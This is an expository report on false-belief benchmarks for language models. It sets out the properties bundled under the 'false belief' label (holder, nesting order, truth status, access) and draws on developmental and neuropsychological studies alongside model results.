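# False-belief benchmarks for language models: the separate properties behind one label

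## The false-belief task and what its label records

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and other mental states to oneself and others. The term comes from a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff on chimpanzees. The standard test is the false-belief task, in which a respondent has to say what a person thinks or will do when that person is wrong about the facts. Psychologists devised the task for young children, and researchers now also give it to large language models, using fixed sets of stories and questions, known as benchmarks, that often contain thousands of items. These benchmarks mostly report endpoint accuracy, which is the share of final answers that are correct and doesn't show how the model reached them.

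### One story and four questions

Alice puts a ball in a box and leaves the room. While she is away, Bob moves the ball to a basket. Then Alice comes back. This is an unseen transfer, in which an object changes place without one character seeing it happen. Such a story usually comes with four questions.

- The reality question: where is the ball really? In the basket.
- The memory question: where was the ball at the beginning? In the box.
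- The first-order belief question: where does Alice think the ball is? In the box.
- The second-order belief question: where does Bob think Alice thinks the ball is? In the box, since Bob knows that she was out of the room.

"Order" here means the depth of nesting, so "Alice thinks X" is first order and "Bob thinks Alice thinks X" is second order. The reality and memory questions are controls. If a respondent gets one of them wrong, a wrong answer about Alice may show only that the respondent lost track of the story.

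In this plain version, the second-order question has the same answer as the first-order one, so a respondent who ignores Bob will still get it right. The two answers differ if Alice watches the move through a window without Bob noticing her. Alice then thinks the ball is in the basket, but Bob thinks that she thinks it is in the box.

### From children to language models

Alice's belief has to be false because, when a person's belief is true, an observer can predict where she will look from the object's location, without considering what she thinks. Predicting from her belief gives a different answer only when that belief is false. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others made this argument in their comments on the chimpanzee paper, and Bloom and German (2000) retrace it in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*.

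In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tested whether children understand that someone can hold a false belief. In their best-known story, a boy called Maxi believes his chocolate is in a blue cupboard, but it was moved to a green one while he was away. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this story as the textbook case. Children aged three to nine watched two such sketches and had to show where the protagonist would look for the object. None of the 3–4-year-olds correctly pointed to the original location both times, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds, according to the abstract on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page. Wimmer and Perner also checked whether children answered wrongly because they had forgotten where the object was at first. Only about 20% of the 4–6-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten, so most of the errors needed some other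 explanation.

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) described the best-known version of the task, a simplification for children with autism, in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and a doll called Anne moves it to her own box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will look for her marble, where it really is, and where it was in the beginning. The 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down's syndrome and 27 preschool children with no diagnosis who took part all answered the reality and memory questions correctly on both trials. On the belief question, 23 of the preschool children and 12 of the children with Down's syndrome were right both times, while 16 of the autistic children were wrong both times, pointing to where the marble really was. On the second trial the marble went into the experimenter's pocket and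 those 16 pointed there, so they were not just pointing at the box out of habit.

The control questions are important to this result because they rule out a failure to follow or remember the events. They still leave several possible explanations, such as a child not registering that Sally missed the move, or registering it but being unable to set aside what he himself knows.

Some early machine versions of the task used no language. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, describe grid worlds in which the experimenters swap the position of an object that an artificial agent wants, and another program has to predict where the agent will go. Language models can be given the original story because it is already text. ToMi, a question-answering benchmark that Le and colleagues published in 2019, became a model for later benchmarks, and *Belief-reality separation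 lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) still counts benchmarks modelled on the Sally–Anne task as the standard evaluations. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review later studies. Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new stories, so that models could not have memorised them, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. On ToMBench, whose items are also new, GPT-4 scored roughly ten percentage points below people. Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3.5 often failed when a small change, such as making a bag transparent, removed the false belief from the story.

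Those models are now old, and the standard item has become easy. In January, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reported that GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 answered every first-order and second-order Sally–Anne story correctly. There were only three stories at each order, and all the models scored zero on one kind of altered story. By November, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) could take success on the classic task as its starting point.

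The most recent figures for named frontier models are from October, in *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its stories are harder than the classic one, with many other events that change what people believe, and its questions call for open-ended answers. Answering directly, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol got 92.0% of the first-order questions right and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 69.5%. On the half of the material written as prose narrative, with a prompt to reason step by step, they reached 94% and 93%. Deeper nesting remains hard. When four models answered directly, their mean score fell from 73.5% on first-order questions to 20.0% on fourth-order questions. Extended thinking raised the fourth-order mean to 60.5%.

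### A label on a task and a label on a belief

In most benchmarks, "false belief" names a kind of experiment. ToMBench groups its 2,860 items under eight experimental paradigms. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) collects 8,513 entries and 46 paradigms, including location false beliefs, stories about lies, and tests of hidden emotion. It also assigns each question to one of 36 narrower abilities.

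This kind of sorting is useful. Across 22 models, Tong and colleagues found that most scores were between 80% and 95% on emotion, desire and non-literal language, but the median was about 20% on questions about what another person perceives. They also found that accuracy on items from established paradigms clusters at 90–100%, so these items no longer separate the better models. But a paradigm label is assigned to a template, and every item written from that template gets the same label, regardless of the particular beliefs in its story.

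The OmniToM benchmark labels belief propositions instead of whole stories. A belief proposition is one minimal statement of what one person takes to be true. The story of Alice and Bob contains at least three: Alice thinks the ball is in the box, Bob thinks it is in the basket, and Bob thinks Alice thinks it is in the box. Only the first belief is false, because the ball is in the basket. A benchmark that labels the whole story "false belief" gives all three the same label, even though a model can answer a question about Bob's own belief just by reporting where the ball is.

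For a proposition, five properties need recording. In the case of Alice's belief that the ball is in the box they are as follows.

| Property | Alice's belief |
|---|---|
| Holder | Alice has this belief; Bob and the reader do not |
| Truth status | The story contradicts it, because the ball is in the basket |
| Holder's access | Alice saw the ball in the box, and neither saw nor heard of the move |
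| Stated or inferred | The text never says what she thinks, so the reader must work it out |
| Outdated or not | The belief was correct until Bob moved the ball |

The classic template sets all five properties at once, nearly always in this combination. Small changes to the story can vary them separately. Adding the sentence "Alice still thinks the ball is in the box" states her belief and changes nothing else. If the box was empty from the start and Bob lied to her about it, her belief is false but was never true, so it is not outdated. If such properties always occur together in a set of items, we cannot tell apart their effects on a model's answers.

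### Why one score may be too few

The case against relying on a single accuracy figure has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A false-belief item makes several demands on the respondent.
2. Those demands can occur apart from one another.
3. A model can fail to meet one demand while it meets another.
4. Therefore nobody can tell from the score alone which demand a model failed to meet.

Hardly anyone disputes that the items make several demands. Bloom and German point out that a child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look and not where she *should*. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, give the same idea a formal shape. For a person *a*, a sequence of events *e* and a set of rules *R* about who sees and hears what, they define

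*H* = Access(*a*, *e*, *R*)

*b* = Update(*b*₀, *H*, *R*)

where *H* is the evidence that has reached the person, *b*₀ is her initial belief and *b* is her present one. For Alice, Access leaves Bob's move out of her evidence, and Update, with nothing new to work on, returns the old belief. The formulas make it easy to see how little a wrong answer reveals. A model that wrongly includes the move in Alice's evidence will answer "basket". So will a model that gets her evidence right and then reports the ball's latest location anyway. And a model that overlooked the move altogether will answer "box", which scores a point.

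Experiments with children provide evidence that the demands can occur separately. In Deborah Zaitchik's false-photograph task, someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. Like Alice's belief, the photograph no longer matches the world, but nobody believes anything false. Three-year-olds fail both this task and the false-belief task, while older autistic children pass this task and still fail the false-belief task. Bloom and German conclude that the autistic children have a specific difficulty with false beliefs, but that the results do not establish this for three-year-olds. The two groups quite possibly fail the belief question for different reasons.

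Recent evidence indicates that many language models fail selectively. Yin and colleagues gave models the event record of a household task and asked separately about the state of the house, the evidence each person had obtained (access) and what each person believed. The small model Qwen3.5-4B got 93.1% of the facts about the house right but only 33.8% of the access entries. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99.0% on the house, 75.8% on access and 71.2% on belief. The access scores call for some caution because that question covers every location a person has ever seen or heard reported, including locations that later events made obsolete, which is more than one needs to work out a present belief. Qwen3.5-9B did far better on belief (60.3%) than on access (24.2%).

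A model can also recognise a character's mental state but fail to use it to predict or judge the character's behaviour. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on SimpleToM, a benchmark with three questions for each story. The model recognised the character's mental state 99.4% of the time, predicted the resulting behaviour 28.9% of the time and judged that behaviour correctly 26.2% of the time. The three scores average 51.5%, which is far from each of them.

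Averages can also mislead about how models rank. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared models on nine benchmarks. One of the models, Jev, picks from a list of options and returns a probability for each. Jev led GPT-3.5 by 73.2% to 71.6% overall. Without the benchmarks' own control questions, GPT-3.5 led by 70.9% to 69.1%, so the ranking depended on the mix of questions in the total.

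The conclusion matters most for scores in the middle of the range. In the household task, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.4% on each of the three questions, which covered the state of the house, access and belief, so it made almost no errors to diagnose on those questions. The conclusion also matters for high scores that a model could have earned through a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer on some items without tracking anyone's belief.

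### The complaint in its early form

Bloom and German argued against the task long before anyone gave it to a language model. Their first reason is that passing it takes more than theory of mind, as the list of demands and the photograph task suggest. Psychologists have argued for decades over how much these other demands explain younger children's failures. According to Westra (2016) in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, empiricists hold that children acquire the concept of belief at around four, when they begin to pass, while nativists hold that younger children already have the concept but fail because of limited attention and self-control. Pass rates by age are compatible with either view.

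Their other reason is that theory of mind involves more than passing the task. Daniela O'Neill found that two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf named it and pointed to it more often if their parent had been out of the room when it was put there. These children are well below the age at which children pass the task, yet they adjust to what another person knows. Three-year-olds also pretend, and follow other people's pretending, far better than older autistic children do, although both groups fail the task.

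Bloom and German did not want to abolish the test. They thought we could learn much about a child or an animal from its success on the test, but not necessarily from its failure. This reasoning applies poorly to language models. A two-year-old or a chimpanzee has not learned the test's template from the psychology literature, but a model may have learned it because false-belief stories are common in training text.

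To learn how a model succeeds at the task, Sahin and colleagues measured how much each of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, contributed to the answer. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, and compared stories about beliefs, stories about photographs, and short Python programs in which a variable either keeps an old value or follows a change. Largely the same heads responded in all three when a representation no longer matched the current state of things. The pattern across heads for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.90 with the one for code. They then altered the activity of 22 of these heads while the model read belief stories. An adjustment derived from photograph stories moved the model towards the alternative answer slightly more strongly than one derived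 from belief stories. A good part of the processing that produces the answer "box" for Alice would also produce it for an old photograph of the ball, though Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms used only for beliefs.

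## Who holds the belief

The holder is whoever the respondent must attribute a belief to. The question "whose belief?" combines three separate questions: which character has the belief, how deeply it is nested inside other people's beliefs, and whether the holder is a third party, the user talking to the model, or the model itself.

Suppose Alice and Bob both see a ball in a box. Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. Bob now falsely believes that the ball is in the box. Alice correctly believes that Bob thinks it is there. Her belief is true even though the belief she attributes to him is false, so the label "false" is ambiguous unless we say whose belief it describes.

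### Which character

Mixing up who believes what is easier in a group conversation than in the classic story, which has one person who missed the move and one who made it. FANToM, a benchmark that Kim and colleagues published in 2023, uses small talk that people join and leave. It asks what one named participant believes and which participants know a given fact. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a rerun of 174 of FANToM's 870 question sets on recent models. GPT-5.5 answered every belief-related question about a scenario correctly in 67.4% of cases, compared with 12.3% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 87.5% for the graduate students in the original study. The recent models did better at identifying one person's belief than at listing everyone who knew something. The format may explain part of that gap, because the questions about one person's belief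 were multiple choice and the listing questions were not.

One of the errors in the rerun is debatable. Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The test question is whether Collin believes that Nina knows about the tradition. The reference label (the answer scored as correct) is no, because Nina was not there for the explanation. The model answered yes, because Collin seems to have mistaken Nina for Elena. That is a reasonable reading of the conversation, but the benchmark scored it as a failure to track beliefs.

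### How deeply nested

A second-order question adds a second holder, so the respondent has to track what one person knows about another person's evidence. If Alice secretly watches through a window as Bob moves the ball from the box to the basket, she thinks it is in the basket, but Bob thinks that she thinks it is in the box. A third-order question adds something only if the story has another twist, such as Bob noticing Alice at the window without her realising it. Bob then correctly thinks that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket, while Alice thinks that Bob thinks that she thinks it is in the box. Only the third-order answer is "box", so a respondent who stops one layer early will wrongly answer "basket".

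Many benchmark questions have the extra names without the extra twist. You and colleagues give the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake's last move together, and each knows that the others did, the answer is simply where the cake went. To measure this, they split a question about *k* people into *k* chains: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. For each chain *j* they find the latest event that determines its answer, *s*ⱼ, and count how many different events there are:

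*r* = |{*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ}| ≤ *k*

They call *r* the effective order. In the cake example, *k* is 4 and *r* is 1. At the highest level of three existing benchmarks, *r* equalled *k* for 36.2% of questions in ToMi, 6.6% in ExploreToM and 2.5% in Hi-ToM, which goes up to fourth order. In 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the correct answer was also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter chain.

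This bears on the best-known claim about higher orders, made in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested five models on true-or-false statements about seven handwritten stories and collected 29,259 responses from adults in the UK. They count the respondent as one of the minds, so their order 2 is what this report calls first order. These are the percentages of correct answers for the two best models and for people.

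| Order as Street and colleagues count it | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 95 | 73 | 82 | 93 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 95 | 79 | 77 | 71 |
| Adults | 96 | 93 | 82 | 98 | 82 |

Overall, GPT-4 scored 89% and the adults 90%. The adults' lead at order 5 was statistically significant, but GPT-4's lead at order 6 was not. Street and colleagues counted a statement as correct if most respondents got it right, so the human row gives the accuracy of a majority vote, not of a typical adult.

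An audit of these statements by You and colleagues, which used a language model to annotate the events, found that the average effective order rose only from 1.00 at the lowest level to 2.00 at the highest. Some statements gained their extra "orders" from clauses joined by "and", which add mental states without nesting them. In 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three nested layers, the nested mental state appears explicitly in the story. The adult-level result is real, but it mostly reflects performance on long sentences that describe beliefs with fairly little nesting.

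Difficulty does not rise steadily with depth in that table, and results in other studies are just as uneven. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, ran nine models on Hi-ToM. From first to fourth order, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76.2% to 19.6%, while DeepSeek-V3 fell only from 65.0% to 60.8%. DeepSeek-V3's small drop may be partly due to the shortcuts that You and colleagues found in Hi-ToM. Part of DeepSeek-R1's large drop may come from faulty labels. Hi-ToM presents each question twice, with different prompts, and You and colleagues found that for 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions, the two copies have different reference labels. None of the first-order questions have this fault. A model that gives both copies the same answer therefore cannot score above about 77% at fourth order.

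The cleanest figures come from HopToM, the benchmark that You and colleagues built so that *r* always equals *k* in its main questions. The mean accuracy of four models' direct answers fell in two steps between first and fourth order. It dropped to 44.6% at second order, held at 43.6% at third, and dropped again at fourth. It did not fall further at fifth order, where it was 21.9%, but this may be an artefact, because the deepest layer of those questions depends on one of the earliest events in the story, and a model that just names an early location can be right. In a small pilot, people who could not reread the stories got 6.7% of the fourth-order questions right, against 41.7% of control questions that also named four people but could be answered with lower-order reasoning.

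*r* is limited as a measure because it counts events in the story, and a respondent may find the answer some other way. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), the task was to act so that someone ended up with a particular belief. Older models did worse on second-order goals than on first-order ones, while the two seemed about equally hard for people and newer models.

Many wrong answers on HopToM would be correct for a different holder of the belief. You et al. tested two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's matched the answer for a shorter chain of believers. At second order, most errors gave the belief of the last person named, as if the question had been "Where does Ben think the cake is?" They then blocked the models' attention to one paragraph at a time. When a model had given a shorter chain's answer,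 blocking the paragraph supporting that answer usually had the largest effect, so the model had used evidence for the wrong perspective.

### Third parties and users

In all these tests the holder is a character, but when someone types "I believe that…", the holder is the user. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, the Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation, which covers both cases. It uses 1,000 sentences from ten subject areas. Half are facts from sources such as Britannica and NASA, and half are similar sentences with a detail changed to make them false. Each sentence goes into 13 question templates, or tasks, which makes 13,000 questions with the options "yes", "no" and "undeterminable".

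Four of the tasks ask whether the sentence is true, in some cases after "I know that" or "I believe that". Six ask whether a person holds a belief that the question has just mentioned. The other three involve nested knowledge, such as "James knows that Mary knows that *p*". The comparison between holders rests on two forms of question:

- "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?"
- "James believes that *p*. Does James believe that *p*?" (or the same with Mary)

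The correct answer is always yes, whether or not *p* is true. According to Suzgun and colleagues' leaderboard, models in the 2024 preprint confirmed 54.4% of the speaker's false beliefs and 80.7% of a third person's.

The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. It covers 24 models and separates GPT-4o (May 2024) and later models from older ones. The publisher's summary on Nature Asia, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports how much less often models acknowledged a belief when it was false than when it was true.

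| Holder | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker ("I believe…") | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| A third person ("Mary believes…") | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models had nearly stopped making the third-person error but had barely improved on the first-person one. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that they confirmed an average of 95% of third-person false beliefs and 62.6% of first-person ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on the speaker's true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Small changes in wording also mattered. When the question became "Do I *really* believe…", Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6%. Performance on nested knowledge varied widely between models, and even correct answers often came with inconsistent reasons. All these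 models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current frontier models.

James Zou, the senior author, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). He tells ChatGPT he believes that humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what percentage he thinks they use. The model explains that the 10% figure is a myth. Zou concludes that models lack a complete or consistent picture of the user.

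The third-person scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the question repeats the statement almost word for word. A model can answer "yes" by matching the two, without understanding what James believes. The same shortcut is available when the speaker is "I", so it is odd that models so often fail to use it there.

### The habit of correcting users

The obvious explanation for KaBLE's first-person gap is that models are correcting the user. They may register the belief correctly and then respond to the mistake in it. Nature Asia mentions this behaviour, and an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain called it "a premature fact check". If that fully explains the gap, it reflects a conversational habit, often a useful one, rather than a failure to attribute beliefs.

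Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, gave ten open-weight models KaBLE's first-person question with 18 different expressions in place of "believe". Accuracy was 28 points higher on true claims than on false ones for "I believe" and 50 points higher for "I vaguely remember", but 14 points lower for "I seriously doubt". They also had another model sort 9,000 samples of written reasoning by strategy. In 42.9% of the samples, the tested model checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, those responses were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others.

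That is only a correlation, so they also varied the instructions. Across four expressions ("believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain"), the models confirmed 48.3% of false beliefs. Telling them their job was not fact checking raised this to 80.7%, and telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. The first instruction raised Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B's accuracy with "believe" from 33% to 96%.

The best reply is that a gap remains, since under the same instruction the models confirmed 94.5% of true beliefs, 14 points more than for false ones, and the gap was 27 points for "I vaguely remember". The test itself also has a flaw. The right answer is always "yes", so an instruction that simply made models readier to say yes would produce the same improvement. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions among the options, which rules out a preference for option A but not a preference for agreeing.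 They checked for a bias toward agreeing in a separate experiment that reduced the models' attention to the claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised confirmation of false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at judging the same kind of claim false fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models gained little or nothing.

On balance, the objection holds for most of the first-person gap, at least in open models. KaBLE is good evidence that models treat a user's false belief differently from James's, but not that they are unable to attribute a false belief to the user. Zou's practical worry still applies, because a model used as a tutor or a doctor's assistant will miss what the user thinks in ordinary use if it has to be told not to check facts.

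### The model itself

When the model holds the belief, there is no user to correct. Ackerman (2026) tested this case in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* with a text game in which the model must act on what it and others know. The model and a teammate, B, play against C and D. Players put objects into containers, move them, and go in and out of a room. Players outside the room don't know what happens inside, and the text leaves out whatever the model missed. At the end of a turn, the model learns who will have to name the contents of a container. It can ask another player, tell another player, or pass. A correct answer earns the answerer's team a point, asking or telling loses half a point, and passing has no penalty.

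Four conditions test different abilities:

- *Own knowledge.* The model has to answer. If it left while others were still inside, the contents may have changed, and it should ask B. If it saw everything, it should pass.
- *Teammate's knowledge.* B has to answer. The model should tell B about a change B missed, and pass if B saw everything.
- *True or false belief.* B has been out of the room, but what B believes may still be correct, for instance because someone put the object back. The model should speak up only if B is wrong.
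- *Teammate or opponent.* The model should share information with B but not help C or D.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ten people recruited through AI-alignment Slack channels on 26 scenarios. Always choosing the same one of the two plausible actions scores 50%. The people did about equally well in all four conditions. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 were at chance throughout. The newest models reached human level in judging what others knew, but no model did notably better than chance in judging its own knowledge.

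Two control experiments help to locate the failure. Both used models that had shown some success without reasoning. One experiment replaced the story with a list of what each player knew.

| Condition | Story | List of who knows what |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 53.2% | 91.9% |
| Teammate's knowledge | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| True or false belief | 64.3% | 97.4% |
| Teammate or opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% |

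So the models could follow the rules and pick the right action when given the facts about who knew what. The other control kept the stories but asked for one-word answers instead of actions. Accuracy was 95.0% on what the teammate knew and 99.7% on the content of the teammate's false belief, but only 61.5% on what the model itself knew. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.3% on the teammate and 52.5% on itself. Neither a reluctance to act nor a habit of telling people things can explain this gap between accuracy on the teammate and accuracy on the model itself.

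The comparison between B and the model is uneven, however, because the story describes the changes that B misses but not those that the model misses. In B's case, the model only has to notice that B was away, while in its own case it has to infer from its absence that something might have happened. The deficit could therefore lie in reasoning about events that the text leaves out, whoever missed them. A fairer comparison would also leave out the changes that B misses.

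Written reasoning removes much of the deficit. When they reasoned in writing, several recent models did as well as people at tracking their own knowledge, and the best models were nearly perfect in all four conditions. Models did better when they used "I" for themselves than when they kept the "you" from the game's wording, although very heavy use of "I" was associated with traces in which the model repeatedly stated that it knew the answer.

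## Whether the belief conflicts with reality

A belief's truth status is whether the story supports it, contradicts it or leaves it open, whoever holds it. Suppose Alice thinks the ball is in the box. Her belief is true if the ball is still there and false if Bob has moved it to the basket. It is open if Bob spent a minute alone in the room and the reader never learns what he did. In all three cases, the answer to "Where does Alice think the ball is?" is the box.

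In a Sally–Anne story, a model can tell from the events whether the belief is true. KaBLE's false statements contradicted facts about the real world, so a model could recognise them as false only from its general knowledge.

The false case is harder in one respect, because the respondent knows that the ball is in the basket and has to keep this out of the answer. Samson, Apperly and colleagues (2005), in *Seeing it my way*, point out that the classic task combines two demands. The respondent has to realise that someone else has a different view, and then attribute to that person a belief the respondent knows is false. A respondent who can do the first may still fail at the second.

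### What a true-belief control adds

A respondent can pass every usual false-belief item by naming the object's original location. A true-belief control reveals this strategy by using a matched item in which the holder learns of the change and is therefore right. For example, Alice stays in the room and watches Bob move the ball.

| How the respondent answers | Alice misses the move | Alice watches the move |
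|---|---|---|
| Names the ball's first location | Right | Wrong |
| Names the ball's latest location | Wrong | Right |
| Works out what Alice thinks | Right | Right |

Only results from both items in the pair can distinguish the first row from the third. Ullman's test of GPT-3.5 allowed a similar comparison by making the bag transparent, which left the story almost unchanged but made the character's belief true.

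The order in which a text mentions the two places can also reveal the answer. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses a set of 192 passages that Trott and colleagues wrote in 2023 from 12 templates. In each passage, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, and the first character either sees the move or misses it. Every passage mentions both locations twice, and the set covers all the orders of first and last mention, so a model that simply repeats the last place mentioned will do badly on part of the set.

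True beliefs are usually the easier half of such a pair. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, people succeeded less often when they had to bring about a false belief. In the tasks that required actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of its odds with a true one. For example, a 90% success rate with true beliefs would correspond to 60% with false ones. Misleading someone can also take more planning than informing them, so this gap may have little to do with setting aside the truth.

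### Knowing the truth and not knowing it

Psychologists compared two tasks in which someone has a false belief to find out whether setting aside the truth is a separate demand. The participant knows the truth in only one of the tasks. Both use wordless videos in which a man hides a green object in one of two boxes while a woman watches.

In the unknown-truth task, the camera angle keeps the participant from seeing which box the man chose. The woman leaves, the man swaps the boxes, and she comes back and marks the box where she thinks the object is. The participant has to point to the object. The woman missed the swap, so she must have marked the wrong box, and the object must be in the other. The participant realises that she is mistaken before he knows where the object is, so he has no knowledge of its location to set aside.

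In the known-truth task, the participant sees the man put the object in one box and, after the woman leaves, move it to the other. The participant is then asked which box she will open first. As in the classic task, the right answer is the box the participant knows is empty.

Samson and colleagues gave both tasks to WBA, a man with a law degree who had suffered a stroke in the right frontal and temporal lobes. He got 11 of 12 false-belief videos right when he didn't know the truth and 1 of 12 when he did. The second score is well below chance, which means he was consistently choosing the box where the object really was. He got all 12 memory controls right in the known-truth task, so he could follow and remember the events. He saw the correct answer after every video and noticed that he always failed when the woman was out of the room, but he couldn't work out why. He made the same kind of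 error when he had to judge how other people felt about a football match involving his favourite team, where 14 of his 15 errors matched his own view.

Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues (2016), in *Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage*, reported the opposite pattern in two women, IM and KV. Both failed every false-belief video in the unknown-truth task but did well when they knew the truth. Their shared damage was mostly in the left posterior temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain.

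In *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes involved in belief reasoning*, Biervoye, Meert and colleagues (2018) shortened each task to 24 videos, eight of them about false beliefs, to make a clinical test. They tested 124 healthy adults aged 18 to 74 and 21 patients with brain damage. The table gives the false-belief results for the healthy adults and for the patients whose results differed most clearly between the tasks.

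| Participant | Truth unknown | Truth known |
|---|---|---|
| WBA | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Patient 12 (2018) | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| IM | 0 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| KV | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Patient 11 (2018) | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Healthy adults | 88.2% | 98.6% |

The table doesn't establish two abilities that can each fail without the other, and it is weak evidence about the effect of knowing the truth, because the tasks differ in more than the participant's knowledge. The known-truth question asks what the woman will do, while the unknown-truth question asks only where the object is, so the participant has to think of her belief unprompted. IM and KV showed the same contrast in a second pair of tasks. KV scored 2 out of 12 when asked what was in a container and 12 out of 12 when asked what a neighbour thought was in it. Biervoye and colleagues conclude that IM and KV failed to take someone's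 belief into account unless the question directed them to that person. They add that in the unknown-truth tasks a participant can tell that the person is mistaken, but cannot yet tell what she believes.

This difference in the questions cannot explain WBA's failure, because he failed the task whose question drew attention to the woman, which should have helped him. His case and that of patient 12, who made no errors on the control videos, are good evidence that a person can infer a false belief but be unable to answer from it when he knows the truth. The two cases don't establish how specific this problem is to reasoning about other people's minds. WBA also did poorly on a test of inhibition that involved no other people, though the 2018 paper cites later evidence that setting aside one's own view relies partly on processes specific to perspective taking.

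Two cases also give little idea of how common the problem is. In 2018, Biervoye and colleagues classed three of their 21 patients as impaired in setting aside their own view, two of them only mildly. Two more were impaired in considering another person's belief unprompted. One of those two had already taken part in the 2016 study and, judging by her age and diagnosis, was IM. The healthy adults did worse when they did not know the truth, so setting it aside was evidently easy for them in this task, and the other demands of the unknown-truth task mattered more.

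The 2018 study also shows why true-belief trials are useful. In the unknown-truth task's true-belief videos, the man lifted the boxes without swapping them, so the woman's mark was correct. A 40-year-old stroke patient got all eight false-belief videos right but only two of the four true-belief ones. Biervoye and colleagues suspect he used a superficial strategy, such as choosing whichever box the woman did not mark. Four videos are too few to be sure, but his false-belief score alone would have given no reason to suspect this.

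### Children who fail when the belief is true

Three-year-olds typically pass true-belief controls but fail false-belief items by naming the object's real location. *Discrimination of False Response from Object Reality in False Belief Test* reports that they do better when the real object is absent, which fits the idea that knowing the truth interferes with their answers.

From about age four, many children pass false-belief items but begin to fail the true-belief controls, saying that a character who watched the object move will look in the old place. They don't reliably pass both until about eight to ten. Several laboratories have found this pattern, and Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025) compared two explanations of it in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*

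One explanation is that these children reason only from who saw what, without any idea of belief. Psychologists call this perceptual access reasoning, and *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* explains how it works. The child assumes that a character who saw the move knows where the object is and will search correctly, while one who missed it doesn't know and will search in the wrong place. With only two boxes, the wrong place is the old box, so the child passes the false-belief item. Many true-belief stories, however, have the character watch the move, leave briefly and return, to keep them parallel to the false-belief version. When she returns, she can't see the object inside its box, so a child using this rule concludes that she doesn't know where it is and will go to the wrong box.

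The other explanation is that the question is odd. Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks*, argue that people don't normally ask what someone believes unless she might be wrong. When everyone has just watched the object move, it seems like a trick question, and children old enough to notice this look for the catch. In earlier experiments, the difficulty disappeared when the task involved no words or when the experimenter announced a "baby question".

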